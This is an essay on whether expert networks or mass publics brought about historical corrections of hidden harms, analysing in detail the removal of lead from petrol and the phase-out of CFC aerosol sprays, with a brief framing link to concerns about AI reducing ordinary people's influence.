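# Who Drove Historical Corrections: Experts or Broad Publics?

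## What the question is and how to tell who caused a reform

Societies sometimes discover that an ordinary product, practice or institution is doing serious harm, and put a stop to it. Governments took lead out of petrol and phased out chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. The British Parliament quashed the convictions of sub-postmasters who had been found guilty on evidence from faulty accounting software. Each of these is a correction, meaning a lasting change of law, policy or practice that ends or sharply reduces a harm that people had accepted or denied. People have long disagreed about who brings corrections about.

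One account credits mass democratic pressure, because politicians and companies leave a profitable harm alone until so many voters, consumers or protesters object that they can't ignore it. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson called a version of this the "public-interest" theory of regulation. In Gustavsson's summary in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), legislators act because a broad social movement mobilises them or a dramatic crisis jolts them.

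The rival account credits reform to a few scientists, officials, litigators, journalists and activists, and holds that most people know little about the matter. This ignorance is understandable. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, points out that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, which also limits their ability to punish politicians who hurt them. The expert account does not require experts to be disinterested. American administrative law long treated agencies as neutral professionals applying technical skill to goals set by Congress, but by 1982 DeLong reported in *Models of Regulation* that hardly anyone outside the legal profession believed this.

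Who drove past corrections matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers expect AI to erode the influence of ordinary people, a process that Jan Kulveit and colleagues named in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If small groups have made most corrections, a society might still be able to correct its mistakes after most citizens lose their say, as long as those groups stay independent. But a panel of experts could not replace the public if corrections needed millions of people with votes to cast and money to spend. Definitions of human influence often leave out who holds it. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 without settling which people hold the influence.

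### Publics, expert networks and entrepreneurs

The broad public means large numbers of ordinary people acting as voters, consumers, protesters, jurors or audiences. Campaign organisations are hard to classify because they can have both a large membership and a small professional staff. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, a 1998 essay on American environmental law, Melnick gives the National Wildlife Federation's membership as 5.6 million, but also credits a few committed, poorly paid staff lawyers and lobbyists with shaping the Clean Air Act over many years. It makes sense to count the staff as activists, and the members as a broad public only when they act in large numbers, such as by writing to Congress.

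The standard term for a network of experts is *epistemic community*. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share four things, which scientists who study air pollution can illustrate. They share values (early deaths are worth preventing), beliefs about causes (fine particles cause those deaths), standards of evidence (they reject the same weak studies), and a policy enterprise (they work for tighter limits on emissions). The shared policy enterprise distinguishes an epistemic community from an academic discipline.

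In Haas's account, such a network gains power when officials face a problem they do not understand, ask specialists to interpret it, and delegate some responsibility to them. Specialists make their influence last by taking posts inside ministries and international secretariats. Haas added that how far states follow the experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power between states. John Ikenberry's study in Haas's collection, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found expert agreement possible only in areas removed from political contest.

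A policy entrepreneur is a single person, who need not be an expert. John Kingdon, who popularised the term in the 1980s, meant someone who invests time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in getting an idea adopted, hoping for some later return. Such people may hold elected office, run a pressure group or work in a research institute. The usual example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate. Melnick, drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, explains that Nader's method was to label legislators' votes as for or against the consumer and let journalists and rival candidates use the labels.

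### Why diffuse harms seldom raise a movement unaided

Reformers need entrepreneurs because of how costs and benefits are distributed. Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who gains. When a few pay and a few gain, as in a quarrel between unions and employers, organised groups fight over the policy. When many pay and few gain, as with a tariff for one industry, the few lobby quietly. When everyone pays and everyone gains, general opinion matters most. Most corrections of a profitable harm belong to the fourth type, which Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, where a handful of companies bear the cost of reform and the whole population shares the benefit.

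The economist Mancur Olson set out the difficulty in 1965. As Walker (1983) summarised him, people who become aware of a common threat do not organise spontaneously, because each of them will enjoy the remedy whether or not they helped to win it. In an invented example, a solvent earns its three makers 60 million dollars a year and costs each of 100 million people two dollars a year in illness. The harm comes to 200 million dollars, more than three times the profit. But each maker has 20 million dollars a year at stake and will hire lawyers to protect it. For a citizen, an evening spent writing to her representative is worth more than the two dollars she might recover, and she would recover them anyway if other people wrote.

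Hidden harms make organising even harder. Illness ruins a few thousand lives rather than taking two dollars from everyone, and its victims would have every reason to organise if they knew who they were. The teaching text *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, from The Political Analyst's Toolkit, gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot form a lobby because they do not yet know they will be victims.

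Wilson thought reform was possible. Gustavsson quotes his view that important new policies follow a change of opinion, which can come from dramatic events, unusual leadership, new elites and the slow effect of ideas in the mass media. In the 1960s Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised business groups. Once such an issue is under debate, legislators can gain much by attacking an identifiable villain and little by compromising.

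There are several objections to Wilson's scheme. The Political Analyst's Toolkit does not use his categories because politics helps to decide who bears the costs, which makes the supposed cause partly an effect. It sorts issues by which side has organised instead. DeLong relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, as is usual in the early years of a hidden harm. Olson's argument also makes it hard to explain why so many mass-membership groups exist. Melnick answers that members give small sums to a cause they believe in, though he adds that the Environmental Defense Fund and similar groups at first relied on grants from the Ford Foundation and other wealthy patrons. So Wilson's claim holds in a modest form, in which diffuse publics can become a force but usually need somebody with money, time or a public platform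 to start them off.

### Five tasks

Arguments about who caused a reform often go wrong because the two sides describe different stages of it. Dividing a correction into five tasks keeps these stages separate.

Noticing a harm means suspecting that something accepted is hurting people. Proving it means assembling evidence that an unwilling official or judge cannot easily dismiss. Forcing it onto the agenda means making those in power treat it as something they must settle. Deciding to act is the vote, the ruling, the regulation or the company's withdrawal of the product. Enforcing the decision means making people who oppose it comply.

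*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats reaching the agenda and winning adoption as separate problems, since governments take up many proposals that they never enact. Climate change is a well-documented example. According to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a history of scientific advice on climate change, 89 participants from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, in 1985, confirmed the warming trend and began to press for political action. A follow-up workshop in 1987 suggested cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 66%. In June 1988, Congress held hearings because the summer was so hot and dry, and the NASA scientist James Hansen testified that he was 99% certain the warming of the 1980s was not due to chance. That same year, a conference in Toronto called on rich countries to cut emissions by 20% by 2005.

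Experts had noticed the harm, gathered much of the proof and, with help from the drought and the press, put the issue on the agenda. Governments then declined the proposed policies but set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose chairman the member governments elect. Haas came to see the panel as an attempt by governments to regain control over scientists who had moved too fast. He also blamed the governments' refusal on the cost of action, its unequal distribution between countries and the reluctance of the United States. An epistemic community can therefore complete the first three tasks and still fail at the fourth, getting policies adopted.

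Enforcement should be listed separately for a similar reason. Marver Bernstein, whose 1955 book on regulatory commissions Melnick discusses, thought that most regulatory laws come out of brief bursts of public agitation. The public then loses interest, and the commission gradually comes under the control of the industry it oversees. American reformers of the 1960s and 1970s had read this literature and tried to prevent that pattern by writing strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue into their statutes. These provisions soon mattered. After President Nixon signed the Clean Air Act of 1970, his administration pressed the Environmental Protection Agency to go slow, and environmental groups sued and won many of the cases.

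### The counterfactual test

To find out whether an actor caused a correction, we ask whether and when it would have happened without that actor. This is a stricter test than whether the actor was present or campaigned, and much stricter than whether the actor benefited. Melnick borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported laws closing bars on Sundays. The Baptists did so from conviction, and the bootleggers because the laws shut their competitors for a day. Melnick thinks the bootleggers are usually the junior partners, who neither start the policy nor could sustain it alone, though a historian who looked only at profits would credit them.

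To see how the test works, suppose dry cleaners in some country use a solvent that slowly destroys the kidneys. In year 3 a hospital toxicologist links the disease to the solvent. In year 6 a group of sick workers sue the manufacturer and obtain its internal test results through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. In year 8 voters remove a government whose industry minister represents the town with the manufacturer's factory. In year 9 the new government bans the solvent.

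Without the toxicologist, the workers would not know what made them ill, so they would not sue and the new government would have nothing to act on. If another hospital found the link twelve years later, the ban would come twelve years late. Without the lawsuit, the manufacturer would keep its test results secret and publish reassuring studies, and the new ministry would order a review that lasted five years. Without the election, the old minister would take no action before losing office four years later.

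The scientist, the lawsuit and the election were all necessary for a ban in year 9. Without any one of them, there would have been no ban that year. Crediting each with the whole ban therefore adds up to three bans, when there was only one. Giving each a third of the credit would wrongly imply that two of them together would have achieved two thirds of a ban, when they would have achieved none. The delays of twelve, five and four years cannot serve as shares of the credit either, but they do measure how hard each actor was to replace, and the scientist was by far the hardest.

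Real cases complicate the test in two ways. First, if two hospitals had found the link in the same month, removing either one would have changed nothing, so neither would get credit under the test, even though there would have been no ban if neither had found it. The question about experts and publics therefore has to be about whole classes of actor, and about what would have happened with no independent toxicologists at all or with no competitive elections. Second, the voters in year 8 may have been angry about pensions and never have heard of the solvent. The election was necessary, but they did not set out to correct anything. A minister might also act with no election in sight, out of fear of voters whom the issue has not yet roused (their latent public power).

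Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is always indirect. Haas and his contributors compared policymakers' beliefs and conduct in one country over time, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. These comparisons are useful but always imperfect, because countries differ in much besides their experts. Studying a single decision closely can sometimes give better evidence. Melnick judges it highly unlikely that Congress would have considered its 1977 rules protecting areas with clean air if the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had not won a surprising court victory several years earlier. He also cites Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's finding that eastern coal producers could not have won the scrubber requirement in the same law without the environmentalists. Neither ally was sufficient alone in that instance, as in the solvent case.

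### The choice of cases

Most of the evidence comes from eight histories: leaded petrol, the ozone layer, thalidomide, Minamata disease, tobacco, asbestos together with the PFAS chemicals, the British Post Office convictions, and a pair of reforms that governments and courts made against hostile opinion. The pair consists of the abolition of the death penalty, which national majorities opposed, and the desegregation of American schools, which most people opposed in the South but not in the country as a whole. Most of the eight concern harms that were hidden and that somebody eventually corrected, and both features bias the result.

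When a harm can be detected only with a laboratory, a medical register or a company's files, an expert or an insider will nearly always be the first to find it. Choosing such cases therefore almost inevitably favours experts on the questions of who noticed the harm and who proved it. A set of cases about votes for women or the eight-hour working day would look very different, because the people who suffered those wrongs already knew about them. The histories are a fairer guide to who forced the issue, who decided and who enforced the decision.

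Because this report chooses harms that were eventually corrected, somebody completed all five tasks in every case. The set therefore contains no harm that experts proved and governments then ignored for good, and none that a large movement opposed without success. These cases can show that an actor was necessary, or how long a correction was delayed for lack of one, but not how often experts or movements succeed when they try. The large statistical study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page partly remedies this, because it covers proposed changes to American policy whether or not they succeeded.

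Some cases in the set count against a flattering view of experts. In the Minamata and Post Office cases, among others, people with official standing or technical authority defended the error for years, and those who turned out to be right were often outsiders, including the people who had been injured.

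## Taking lead out of petrol

In 1921 General Motors lagged far behind Ford in sales, and its Cadillac engine knocked, meaning that some of the fuel exploded too early in the cylinder. The company's researchers found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking, and by 1923 motorists could buy petrol containing it as Ethyl Gasoline. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, points out that the word "lead" did not appear on the label. Herbert Needleman was a paediatrician who had fought the lead industry himself, and his history openly admires one side.

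The compound soon killed between 13 and 15 of the workers who made it at three plants in New Jersey and Ohio, and made more than 300 psychotic. Some tried to brush imaginary insects off their skin, and workers called one plant the House of Butterflies. Newspapers put the deaths of 1924 on their front pages, the makers suspended sales, and in 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference of industrialists, academic physicians and public health specialists.

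Alice Hamilton, an authority on industrial poisons, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson were among the scientists who warned that leaded petrol would raise lead levels in the general public, not just in factory workers. Their warnings came almost fifty years before any federal limit, but the scientists could not yet measure the harm because cars had only just started to burn the new fuel. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

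### Kehoe's threshold and Patterson's clean laboratory

For the next four decades the industry's case rested on the work of Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had asked to investigate the plant deaths. Kehoe measured lead in men who handled the compound and, for comparison, in men at the same plant who did not. Both groups had lead in their blood, so he concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics objected that his comparison group worked in a lead plant. He then tested people in a village outside Mexico City, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation, although the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery.

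Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead from soil and food, that a healthy adult got rid of about as much as he took in, and that poisoning began only above a threshold. He said he had never seen an untreated case of poisoning below 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, so on his view a person with 25 micrograms had nothing to worry about. Few people were in a position to check his claims. Needleman reports that industry supplied virtually all the money for lead research for about 50 years and gave most of it to Kehoe, who was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation.

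Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came to the subject by accident. In the 1950s he worked out that the Earth is 4.55 billion years old by counting lead atoms in a meteorite. Lead from the air, the water and his own chemicals kept contaminating his samples, so he filtered the laboratory's air, purified the reagents and had his staff wear gowns and masks. He then set out to learn where the lead was coming from.

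He and his colleagues found far more lead at the surface of the Pacific than in deep water, which suggested that it had arrived recently and from above. Lead has four common isotopes (atoms of slightly different weight), and their proportions differ from one ore to another, so the proportions in a sample roughly indicate where its lead came from. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of the work, reports that the proportions in snow from a remote slope of Mount Lassen in northern California matched those in Los Angeles air and San Diego petrol. They were different in lead that had settled on the ocean floor in prehistoric times.

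Patterson then estimated how much lead a person would absorb in a world without industry. His figures were about 1 microgram a day from food, compared with 20 in modern America, and 0.004 micrograms from air, compared with 10 for a city dweller. He estimated that the average American's body held about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He calculated the natural figures from the relation of lead to calcium, barium and other metals in people and their surroundings. Direct measurements from ancient mummies, deep-water tuna and dated layers of Greenland ice later supported his estimates.

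Patterson's paper of September 1965 undid Kehoe's argument by separating two meanings of "normal". A level of 25 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood was typical of Americans but not natural. Kehoe had never measured anyone free of contamination, and his own instruments and chemicals also carried lead. Patterson set the danger level lower too, at 50 to 80 micrograms, which left the average person uncomfortably close to it. But he had not shown that petrol had made any particular child ill.

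Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and recommended publication because he thought it would expose Patterson's ignorance. In June 1966 the two men testified a week apart before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee. Kehoe said that motorists and traffic policemen were taking in no more lead from the air than in 1937, and that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive. Patterson answered that harm increased continuously with the dose, with no sharp threshold. When Muskie asked whether it was logical to distinguish natural from typical levels, Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

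Needleman credits these hearings with starting the government's move away from complacency. The historian Christian Warren, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago*, is more measured about the paper itself, describing it as opening a small fissure that eventually undermined the industry's position.

### Two routes through the Clean Air Act

Around 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, as part of a broad environmental movement in which lead was a minor theme. That December, Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments with hardly a vote against. The law required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by about 90% within a few years. It also let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if it damaged pollution-control equipment or if its fumes endangered public health.

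Protecting equipment was a much easier ground for regulating lead, because EPA did not have to prove that lead had harmed anyone. Carmakers planned to meet the new limits with catalytic converters, devices in the exhaust that turn pollutants into less harmful gases, and lead ruins them. In January 1973 EPA required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol and told manufacturers to design converter-equipped cars to accept nothing else. The law professor Oren, in *When Must EPA Set Ambient Air Quality Standards*, judges that this rule eventually ended the use of lead as an additive.

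A broad public mattered indirectly here. Without public pressure in 1970, Congress would probably not have set such strict limits, and without those limits carmakers would not have needed converters. But most of the people who turned out on Earth Day were not thinking about petrol additives. They resemble the voters in the solvent example, who made a ban possible by voting out a government over pensions.

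Some citizens did campaign against lead itself. Scientist and Citizen (1968), a St Louis committee's magazine, covered local campaigns in Chicago, Rochester and New York alongside an article by Patterson. Oren records that New York and several other cities banned leaded petrol. EPA's weaker national limits then overrode these bans.

Regulating lead on health grounds took much longer. Older cars would go on burning leaded petrol for years, and the dispute was over how much lead refiners could put in it. Refiners objected that low-lead petrol takes more crude oil to make, which was an awkward point during the Arab oil embargo in autumn 1973, and no other federal agency backed EPA. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a two-year-old group of environmental lawyers, had sued over the delay in 1972. On 28 October 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) gave EPA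 30 days to decide, and the agency issued its rule just in time. John Quarles, a senior EPA official at the time, later wrote that amid the scientific dispute and the pressure from both sides EPA "might easily have postponed action indefinitely". His account is unusually direct evidence that the lawsuit made a difference.

The rule required refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all their petrol, leaded and unleaded. EPA had earlier proposed a limit of 1.25 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. The two limits allow the same amount of lead when leaded petrol makes up 40% of output, since 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. But under the averaged limit, a refiner could put more lead into each leaded gallon as unleaded sales grew and still comply. If leaded petrol fell to 25% of output, the rule would allow 2 grams per leaded gallon.

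Ethyl, DuPont and other manufacturers challenged EPA's rule in court. In December 1974 a three-judge panel struck it down by two votes to one, partly because the majority thought the evidence too thin. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The statute allowed EPA to act against an additive whose fumes "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm from petrol lead alone.

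Judge Skelly Wright answered for the majority that EPA needed to show only a significant risk, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He also ruled that the agency did not have to assess lead from petrol separately from lead in food and paint, because lead from every source adds up in the blood. If the manufacturers had won on this point, any of those sources could have escaped control because the others also contributed lead.

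The five judges in the majority had life tenure. Their court was an insulated institution, meaning it could act without immediate punishment by voters or interested parties. If one of the five had voted the other way, EPA would have been left without its rule.

Another NRDC lawsuit achieved less. It sought to make EPA limit lead in outdoor air, and in 1978 the agency set a limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre. NRDC's lawyer, David Schoenbrod, had expected such a limit to force tighter petrol rules. Oren finds that it had little if any effect on them, because EPA believed its existing petrol rules were enough to meet the limit in most areas. The limit mattered mainly to towns near lead smelters.

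### The teeth study and the rule of 1985

Three years after the court let EPA act on a risk, much stronger evidence emerged that lead was affecting children who showed no sign of poisoning. Blood mostly reflects recent exposure, so Needleman collected children's shed milk teeth and measured the lead in the dentine, the layer beneath the enamel, which stores lead for years. Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues (1979), in *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children*, compared 58 children with high dentine lead and 100 with low. The high-lead children scored an average of four to five points lower on a standard IQ test and did worse on measures of attention and speech processing. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that their teachers' ratings of classroom behaviour also differed markedly.

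Children from poorer homes may both absorb more lead and score lower for other reasons, but the researchers checked 39 other variables and found that none explained the gap. A comparison of this kind still cannot exclude every alternative. The Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline* quotes the Lead Industries Association's health director, who insisted that there was no persuasive evidence of any effect on intelligence. Needleman and Patterson also faced attempts to damage their careers.

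The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, disliked the limits on lead in petrol, and Vice-President George H. W. Bush told EPA to consider relaxing or repealing them. Officials from Thriftway, a small refinery in New Mexico, met EPA's head, Anne Gorsuch, and said they would lose money if they had to comply. One participant recalled her telling their lawyer that she could not advise his client to break the law but hoped he "got the message". Gorsuch denied wrongdoing. In February 1982 EPA announced that it might abolish the limits.

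It soon dropped the idea after criticism from legislators, medical authorities, newspaper editorials and its own professional staff. That October it tightened the rule to allow no more than 1.10 grams for each gallon of leaded petrol, which closed the loophole in the average. Oren's account of the dispute mentions no marches or boycotts. Still, the editorials could have roused voters, so latent public power may well have helped to save the rule, though the record does not show how much.

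William Ruckelshaus, who replaced Gorsuch in 1983, had his staff work out what much deeper cuts would cost and save. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) used a computer model of American refineries to find the cheapest way to meet demand with 1.10 grams of lead per leaded gallon, and then with 0.10 grams. The difference was the cost of the rule, which they put at $608 million in 1986.

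The analysts based their estimate of the benefits on a national health survey of the late 1970s, which had measured lead in the blood of a large sample of Americans. Blood lead followed petrol lead closely, even rising in summer when people drove more, and the analysts concluded that petrol had supplied about half of the lead in the average person's blood. They estimated that the new limit would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms per decilitre in 1986. (A decilitre of blood weighs a little over 100 grams, so this is nearly the unit Kehoe used.) Keeping each child below that level would save about $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra schooling, or about $600 million in total.

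| Effect of the 0.10 gram limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower car maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and schooling | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra refining cost | −608 |
| Net benefit | 1,316 |

The table leaves out the effect of lead on men's blood pressure, which would have added almost $6 billion to the benefits, because EPA thought the evidence was too new to rely on. Even without it, the benefits were about three times the cost. Nearly half of the benefits were drivers' savings on exhausts, spark plugs and oil, a finding people could accept whether or not they cared about children's health. The White House budget office, which by one account had earlier wanted to abolish the limits, endorsed taking lead out of petrol.

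EPA (1985) announced limits of 0.50 grams from July that year and 0.10 grams from January 1986. Congress later required refiners to remove the remainder by 1996. The average blood lead of American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the time Needleman wrote in the late 1990s. If petrol supplied about half of the lead in people's blood, removing it cannot explain the whole fall. Less lead in food cans and house paint presumably accounts for much of the rest.

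### Britain and the rest of the world

Britain had no emission limits that obliged carmakers to fit converters, so the argument there centred on health. In 1981 the government decided to lower the limit from 0.40 to 0.15 grams per litre (roughly 1.5 to 0.6 grams per US gallon) by the end of 1985, but to keep leaded petrol. In January 1982 Des Wilson, a campaigner known for running the housing charity Shelter, launched the Campaign for Lead-Free Air, or CLEAR, with money from a property developer. Within weeks *The Times* printed a leaked letter that the chief medical officer, Sir Henry Yellowlees, had written to senior civil servants the year before. He had warned that lead in petrol was very likely reducing the intelligence of many children, and that the cut ministers were defending in public was not enough.

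In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of independent experts, recommended a move to unleaded petrol. It argued that the margin between ordinary and harmful blood lead levels was too narrow. The government accepted the recommendation the same day, and then pushed for the 1985 European law that required member states to make unleaded petrol available by October 1989.

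Wilson is a clear example of a policy entrepreneur. CLEAR was a small office that supplied journalists and members of Parliament with material, and the wider public took part mostly as an audience. The Commission gave ministers a respectable reason to change course, but they did so two months before a general election, after more than a year of bad headlines. It is hard to say how much they were deferring to experts and how much they were worried about losing parents' votes.

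Leaded petrol stayed on sale in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America long after that. NRDC's *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe* describes how the group surveyed leaded petrol use after the 1992 Earth Summit and helped found the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles in 2002. The partnership, based in Nairobi, brought together the United Nations, governments, industry and environmental organisations, and began with sub-Saharan Africa. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, almost a century after the fuel first went on sale.

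NRDC is describing its own success and may well understate what others contributed. But its account describes negotiation among officials, companies and campaign staff, with little sign of mass pressure. These countries also had an easier start than the United States had in 1970, because the harm had already been proven, refiners knew how to make petrol without lead, and many imported cars already had converters.

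### What Patterson did and did not do

Admirers of each scientist tend to give him most of the credit. A Caltech tribute written 50 years after Patterson's paper says he won his war on lead, and cites the Clean Air Act of 1970 as the first evidence. Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, where Needleman taught, quotes the paediatrician Philip Landrigan calling Needleman a key figure in persuading EPA to act.

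Hamilton and Henderson had predicted the harm in 1925, and Patterson discovered its scale. Other scientists, including his collaborator T. J. Chow, were working on related questions in the 1960s, so someone would probably have reached a similar result eventually. But very few laboratories were clean enough to do the measurements, and the industry that paid for nearly all the research had no reason to build one. Patterson may therefore have been the hardest person to replace in the American story.

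Patterson supplied a necessary part of the proof, but official science took years to accept it. When EPA paid the National Academy of Sciences to review airborne lead in the early 1970s, the academy left him off the panel and had employees of the lead companies draft parts of the report. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that lead in air at concentrations below 2 micrograms per cubic metre raised blood lead. EPA's own staff then wrote the health documents on which the agency based its 1973 rule. The academy appointed Patterson to its 1980 review, and he filed a long dissent because he thought the majority too cautious. Needleman's study of teeth appeared too late to influence the 1973 rule or the Ethyl judgment, so it could only have affected the fights of the 1980s.

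Muskie gave Patterson a national platform, but Earth Day and the carmakers' choice of converters did more to force lead out of petrol, and would have done so even if Patterson had only ever studied meteorites. In 1985 EPA estimated that without its new limits refiners would still use 35.7 billion grams of lead in 1988, or about 39,000 US tons. Cars had been emitting some 200,000 tons a year in the early 1970s. Converters and the earlier limits had therefore removed perhaps four-fifths of the lead before the 1985 rule took effect, though nobody can separate their effects exactly.

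Patterson had little part in making or enforcing the decisions. Congress, EPA's administrators and five judges made them, and the agency's economists helped prepare the last one. NRDC's lawyers made EPA act, and legislators, doctors, journalists and EPA's own staff stopped Gorsuch from undoing the result. Without Patterson, leaded petrol would probably still have disappeared from American filling stations as old cars were scrapped. But the case for removing it quickly would have been weaker, and more children would have grown up breathing lead in the meantime.

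## Protecting the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that neither burn nor poison people. Researchers at General Motors developed them for refrigerators in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them under the name Freon. CFCs also propelled hairspray, deodorant and insecticide from aerosol cans. In *Making America great again requires acting on scientific knowledge*, the biologist Elizabeth Hadly (2018) recalls a *New Yorker* article reporting that the output of aerosol cans rose from 4.5 million in 1947 to 2.3 billion in 1968.

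Almost nothing near the ground reacts with CFCs, so they stay in the air for decades. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, he and his co-authors wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would eventually go. In June 1974 they argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, which begins more than 10 kilometres above the ground, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off the molecule. The loose atom then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms instead of the usual two:

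Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A free oxygen atom then bonds with the one the chlorine took, which forms more ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

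Molina and Rowland combined other people's measurements with known chemistry to work out, without doing new experiments, that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone published on chlorine in the stratosphere the same year, so someone else might have linked it to CFCs before long.

### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

After publishing, the two chemists campaigned against CFC sprays. In September 1974, with help from NRDC, the group of lawyers that had sued over lead, they asked people to stop buying the sprays and the government to ban them. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), the chemists warned that losing even 10% of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. In November NRDC petitioned the federal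 Consumer Product Safety Commission for a ban. Congress held its first hearing in December, and in February 1975 an episode of the popular television comedy *All in the Family* brought up the danger.

In June 1975 Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays, to begin in 1977, and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor passed their own. The same month SC Johnson, a large maker of household products, announced at a well-attended press conference that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Sherwin Williams, Bristol Myers and Mennen followed in July. Companies that had changed propellant then advertised against those that had not. The rest of the industry attacked Rowland personally and bought full-page advertisements questioning his findings.

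Federal agencies were slower. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) refused NRDC's petition by three votes to two, because a government task force had recommended waiting for a study by the National Academy of Sciences. In 1976 the academy backed Molina and Rowland and projected that 15 to 18% of the ozone would disappear over a century. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then proposed a phase-out, and the CPSC reversed its decision, though it offered to step aside if EPA acted first. In March 1978 the three agencies ordered an end to non-essential CFC sprays. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October that year.

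### How much of the fall came before the ban

By then, the use of CFCs in sprays had fallen a long way. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) puts releases from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977. This 41% drop came entirely before the federal ban took effect. State and city bans explain very little of it, since Oregon had only about 1% of the US population and the two cities had far less.

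The threat of a federal ban is harder to rule out. The FDA proposed its ban in October 1976, and Resources for the Future's *The chlorofluorocarbon problem* dates the announcement of the ban to 1977, so part of the fall may reflect companies preparing for it. Even SC Johnson made its decision in the same month that the task force recommended restrictions if the academy confirmed the danger. But the CPSC rejected a ban a few weeks later, and other companies kept switching. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) conclude in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, that the market moved faster than the political system. Two figures four years apart cannot show how much of the fall was due to each cause.

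The figures also measure releases of gas rather than shoppers' choices. If a company replaced the CFC in a can with butane, releases fell even if the buyer had never heard of ozone, and the EPA told consumers that they might notice no difference. The alternatives were also cheaper, and Mexico's aerosol makers later switched largely to compete with American sprays that used them. But cost alone would not explain why so many American companies switched in the summer of 1975, because CFCs had presumably been more expensive for years. Customers' worries, and companies' fear of losing customers to rivals, fit the timing better.

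People could also join the boycott with almost no effort, for example by buying a roll-on deodorant. This made Mancur Olson's problem, that nobody will make an effort for a benefit everyone shares, much less serious. Still, in 1977 sprays released almost three-fifths as much CFC as in 1973. The boycott and the publicity around it, with some help from the threat of regulation, greatly reduced these emissions, but the ban was needed to eliminate most of the rest.

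Western European governments had the same scientific papers as the American government, and European companies could buy the same propellants as American ones, but most of these governments rejected a ban on CFC sprays. Sweden was an exception and banned them from 1979. Producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays, while German and Swiss aerosol makers promised a 30% cut by 1979. European companies said they had no alternatives, but Andersen and colleagues point out that the aerosols these companies sold in the United States after the American ban contained no CFCs.

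So neither the science nor the existence of a substitute was enough alone. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the boycott and the ban, because countries with active consumers, such as Sweden and the United States, also tended to regulate. But Europe's choice did cause harm. Ravishankara, Velders and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, estimate that prompt worldwide action in the mid-1970s would have reduced the damage to the ozone layer and brought forward its recovery.

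### From stalemate to the Montreal Protocol

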